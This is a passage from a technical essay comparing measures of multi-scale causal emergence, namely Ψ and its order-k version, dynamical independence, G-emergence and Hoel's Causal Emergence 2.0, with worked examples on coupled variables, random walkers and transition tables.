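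Groups of AI agents suit Ψ better because their parts are obvious and fewer in number. Riedl and Rosas describe an experiment in which ten language-model agents each proposed a number, trying to make the total match a hidden target. The agents could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. With the group's error as V, Ψ was significantly above zero. The interaction between synergy and redundancy predicted success, but neither did so alone.

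This is a clear application of the measure, although the design of the game favours a positive result. Each round, the experimenters computed the group's error and told every agent the direction of that error, so V directly influenced what the agents did next. A positive Ψ would be more surprising in agents that had to coordinate without such a signal.

PIBBSS summarised Spychala's own project in one line, as a "preliminary investigation" of applying these measures to AI safety evaluation. The project was not among the six that PIBBSS highlighted from the twelve fellows, though PIBBSS did list "emergence measures" among the cohort's theoretical strengths. There is no sign of published replies to her talk, or of published studies that use ComplexPy. The two studies of language models used public code for ΦID. Riedl and Rosas list nine software packages for information decomposition and related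 measures. ComplexPy is not one of them, but they say the list is incomplete.

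## Whether these measures capture more than two scales

Spychala calls a measure "multi-scale" if it relates a system's micro scale to its macro scale, so two scales are enough. A stricter definition would also require comparing the whole with groups of parts, such as pairs or triples of birds in a flock. The strictest would require searching the full range of descriptions of a system, from the finest to the coarsest.

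The basic form of Ψ is multi-scale only in Spychala's sense, because the investigator proposes one macro feature and compares it with individual parts. A stricter version of Ψ compares the feature with groups of parts. Dynamical independence, which Spychala planned to add to ComplexPy, includes a search for macro features.

### Comparing the whole with groups of parts

In the theory of Rosas and colleagues, a feature V shows causal emergence of order k if it predicts something about the system's future that no group of k parts predicts. The matching version of Ψ subtracts the information in every such group:

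Ψ(k) = I(V;V′) − Σ I(group;V′), summed over all groups of k parts

If V is the joint parity of three fair bits, and that parity never changes, then Ψ(2) is 1 bit because no pair of bits gives any information about V. If V is instead the parity of the first two bits, and only that parity persists, the basic Ψ is still 1 bit, but Ψ(2) is 0 because those two bits together predict V completely.

The number of groups grows quickly. Ten birds form 45 pairs, 120 triples and 252 groups of five, and the 64 electrodes in the macaque study form 2,016 pairs and 41,664 triples. Larger groups also need more data, because the investigator has to estimate how all their members vary together with V′.

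The double counting grows too, because the groups overlap. Each of ten birds belongs to 9 pairs and 126 groups of five, and Ψ(k) subtracts the information a bird gives on its own once for each group that includes the bird. The basic Ψ over-subtracts only information that several parts share, but Ψ(2) also over-subtracts information that only one part carries. Suppose a fourth bit never changes, and V consists of that bit and the parity of the other three. V gives 2 bits about its own future. The basic Ψ subtracts the fourth bit once and equals 1. Ψ(2) subtracts it three times, once for each pair that includes it, and equals −1, even though no pair reveals the parity.

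Computing Ψ(k) for every k would show roughly how large a group must be before it predicts V. It would not compare different macro features, since V stays the same throughout. A group of five birds is also a full description of half the flock, not a coarser description of the whole flock.

Rosas and colleagues also propose measuring order-k synergy directly. Their method finds the most that can be predicted about the future from a variable that is computed from the whole system but carries no information about any group of k parts. This avoids double counting and does not require a proposed V, but it depends on choosing one way of decomposing information, and current algorithms handle only fairly small systems.

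### Dynamical independence

Barnett and Seth (2021), in *Dynamical independence*, start from the impression that a flock of starlings has a life of its own. They ask whether someone who knows the flock's history would predict its next move better if they also knew the history of every bird. If not, the flock-level feature is dynamically independent. They measure the improvement with transfer entropy:

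T(X→V) = H(V′ | past of V) − H(V′ | past of V and past of X)

The first term is the uncertainty about V's next value given its own history, and the second is the uncertainty that remains after adding the history of all the micro variables. V is dynamically independent when the difference is zero, and a positive difference measures how far V is from dynamical independence. Because the calculation uses all the micro variables jointly, it does not double count information they share.

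The total momentum of an isolated galaxy passes this test, since it stays constant whatever the individual stars do. A feature built arbitrarily from the stars' positions almost certainly fails. A feature that is pure noise also passes, provided the micro variables can't predict it either, so V can pass without predicting itself well.

Barnett and Seth's method also searches for the macro features. A feature's size, m, is the number of values it contains, so a flock's centre of mass in two dimensions has size 2. For linear systems, the candidates are all features made of m weighted sums of the micro variables. Each search starts from random weights, changes them slightly, keeps the change if the transfer entropy does not rise, and repeats until it stops improving. Barnett and Seth run many searches at each size and keep the features where searches get stuck as well as the best one. The method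 is multi-scale in the most demanding sense because it collects these features across all sizes, into what they call an "emergence portrait" of the system.

They tested the search on a nine-variable model whose connections they had chosen. It had three modules, of two, four and three variables. The first influenced the second, and the second influenced the third, with no influence in the reverse direction. They ran 100 searches at each feature size from 1 to 8, and found exactly independent features only at sizes 2 and 6. These were the first module, and the first two modules together, as expected from the connections. They also found a nearly independent feature at size 5.

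The search therefore worked, but the result shows how broad the definition is. The size-2 feature is just two variables that nothing else influences. By the same standard, a single bird that ignored the rest of the flock would be dynamically independent. Rosas and colleagues' definition, by contrast, excludes any feature that copies one part.

An exact zero can also be uninformative. In linear models where the next state depends only on the current one, Barnett and Seth expect independent features of every size for almost any choice of coefficients. If earlier states also matter, they generally expect none. With real data, investigators infer independence when they fail to detect dependence, so a short recording can make a feature look more independent than it is.

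System size is less of an obstacle than for a full information decomposition. Barnett and Seth could search systems of about 20 variables within a day on a workstation, and about 100 with a faster preliminary search. Continuous systems without noise are harder because the transfer entropy becomes infinite. The Kuramoto oscillators, in the form given earlier, are such a system, so combining Spychala's two planned additions would require adding noise or changing the definition.

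She also planned to add G-emergence, which Seth (2010) proposed in *Measuring autonomy and emergence via Granger causality* for features that depend on their parts but are also autonomous from them. It combines how much V's past improves predictions made from the parts with how much the parts' past improves predictions made from V. V must be chosen beforehand.

### Two coupled variables

A small system shows how far Ψ and dynamical independence can diverge. Two variables influence themselves with strength a and each other with strength b:

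x1′ = a·x1 + b·x2 + noise

x2′ = b·x1 + a·x2 + noise

The noise terms are independent and Gaussian, with a variance of 1. Let V = x1 + x2. Adding the equations gives

V′ = (a + b)·V + noise

The separate values of x1 and x2 have dropped out. Once V is known, they don't help predict its future, so T(X→V) is zero. V is therefore dynamically independent for any a and b that keep the system stable, which requires a + b and a − b to lie between −1 and 1. G-emergence is also zero, because adding V to the parts, or the parts to V, doesn't improve predictions.

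Ψ changes with the coupling. Exact formulas for Gaussian variables give these values in bits:

| a | b | V about its own future | Each variable about V's future | Ψ | T(X→V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.737 | 0.278 | +0.181 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.380 | −0.023 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.737 | 0.452 | −0.167 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.208 | 0.096 | +0.015 | 0 |

Ψ is positive in the two rows where the variables do not interact, and negative in the two where they do. The two rows with a = 0.5 differ in V's own behaviour as well as in coupling, because a + b changes. In the first three rows, a + b stays at 0.8, so V follows exactly the same rule, but Ψ still changes sign.

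With no coupling, x1 gives no information about x2's contribution to V. Knowing both variables removes more uncertainty about V than the sum of what each removes alone, so Ψ is positive. Coupling makes x1 and x2 correlated, at 0.45 in the third row. Each variable on its own then predicts V better than it did without coupling, but Ψ counts the information they share twice.

### Random walkers

Liardi, Sas and colleagues (2025), in *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics*, found the same pattern in a chain of random walkers, which are particles that move along a line in random steps. Springs join neighbouring walkers, and V is the centre of mass. Each spring pulls its two walkers equally hard in opposite directions, so the forces cancel in the average. However strong the springs are, the centre of mass moves like a free random walker, and the transfer entropy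 from the walkers to it is zero.

If a force also pulls each walker back towards its resting place, two walkers follow exactly the equations above, where b is the spring's strength. So the first three rows of the table describe the same pair of walkers with no spring, a weak spring and a stronger spring.

For a very long chain without springs, Ψ is positive and Γ is zero, so the centre of mass meets the formal test for causal decoupling even though nothing in the system interacts. Liardi and colleagues' formula gives a Ψ of about 0.31 bits from the second time step to the third, or about 0.26 bits with a spring strength of 0.05. The formula holds only for weak springs, and Ψ stays positive within that range.

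Liardi and colleagues conclude that a positive Ψ can indicate autonomy, meaning that the feature follows a rule of its own, even when there is no higher-order interaction between the parts. They also warn against using the size of Ψ to measure how much emergence or autonomy there is. The table supports this warning, since V is equally independent in every row but Ψ is negative in two of them. It also shows that Ψ can miss autonomy as well as detect it.

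They also tested whether correlations between the walkers hide the effect of the springs. In the ordinary two-walker system, synergy about the pair's future made up a smaller share of the total information as the spring got stronger. When they started the system from a state of maximum entropy, which removes the existing correlation, the share rose with spring strength over short periods. This result depends on using minimum mutual information as the redundancy function, but it fits the explanation above.

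Liardi and colleagues also found that mixing scales can reverse a result. Over short periods, stronger springs raised the integrated information between two walkers. When they replaced one walker with the centre of mass, stronger springs lowered the integrated information. An investigator using scalp electrodes may not know whether a recorded channel is a part or an average of parts, and the two can lead to opposite conclusions.

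### Causal Emergence 2.0

Erik Hoel's revised theory also covers a full range of scales, but it starts from a system's states instead of its parts. In *Causal Emergence 2.0* (Hoel, 2025), a scale is a way of grouping states, and each scale has a table giving the probability of moving from any state or group to any other. Hoel scores the table by subtracting degeneracy from determinism:

determinism = 1 − H(next state | current state) / log2 n

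degeneracy = 1 − H(next state) / log2 n

Here n is the number of states at that scale, and every current state gets equal weight. Determinism is 1 when each state has only one possible successor. Degeneracy is high when different states lead to the same successors. The score is 1 when every state leads with certainty to a different next state.

Hoel follows a single path from the finest grouping to a coarser one and credits each scale with its gain over the one before. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends this to every path, where each grouping's gain is measured against the best of the finer groupings it contains. The groupings with positive gains make up the system's "emergent hierarchy".

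Consider four states, where 1 and 2 each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and 3 and 4 each lead to 3 or 4. The calculation gives:

| Grouping | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 separate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 and 2 together, 3 and 4 separate | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 3 and 4 together, 1 and 2 separate | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 1 and 2 together, 3 and 4 together | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| 1 and 3 together, 2 and 4 together | 0 | None |

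Grouping the states correctly removes the randomness, while a wrong grouping makes everything random. The gains add up to 1.08, more than the maximum score of 1, because two intermediate groupings each get credit for a similar improvement. Gains along Hoel's single path do add up to the maximum, but Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that theirs generally do not.

These four states could belong to two different systems of two bits. In one, the first bit never changes and the second is random. In the other, only the parity of the bits persists. Both have the same transition table once the states are relabelled, so Causal Emergence 2.0 gives them the same hierarchy. Ψ is 0 for the persistent bit, which is one of the parts, and 1 bit for the persistent parity. Hoel's theory thus covers more scales than Ψ but cannot distinguish a collective property from a property of one part. Jansma and Hoel recognise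 that a transition table does not determine a system's elements, and leave an extension to future work.

The theory also requires the complete transition table in advance, with no hidden influences. Ψ and dynamical independence need only recordings, from which an investigator estimates information or fits a model. An investigator could also estimate a transition table from recordings, but a system of ten on-off parts has 1,024 joint states and more than a million transition probabilities. Even with a known table, the number of groupings is a problem, since eight states can be grouped in 4,140 ways. Jansma and Hoel examined all of these groupings for their eight-state examples and used a search that samples paths for networks of 40 states.

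Hoel argues that this extra knowledge is needed to study causation. He objects to information decomposition and dynamical independence because they use mutual information, which changes with how often a system visits each state. Barnett and Seth had criticized his earlier theory, arguing that many continuous systems have no distribution that gives every state equal weight. The two coupled variables are an example, since their values have no upper or lower limit. Hoel answers that the new theory can also find emergence with observed frequencies. He still recommends equal weights, and Jansma and Hoel use equal weights throughout.
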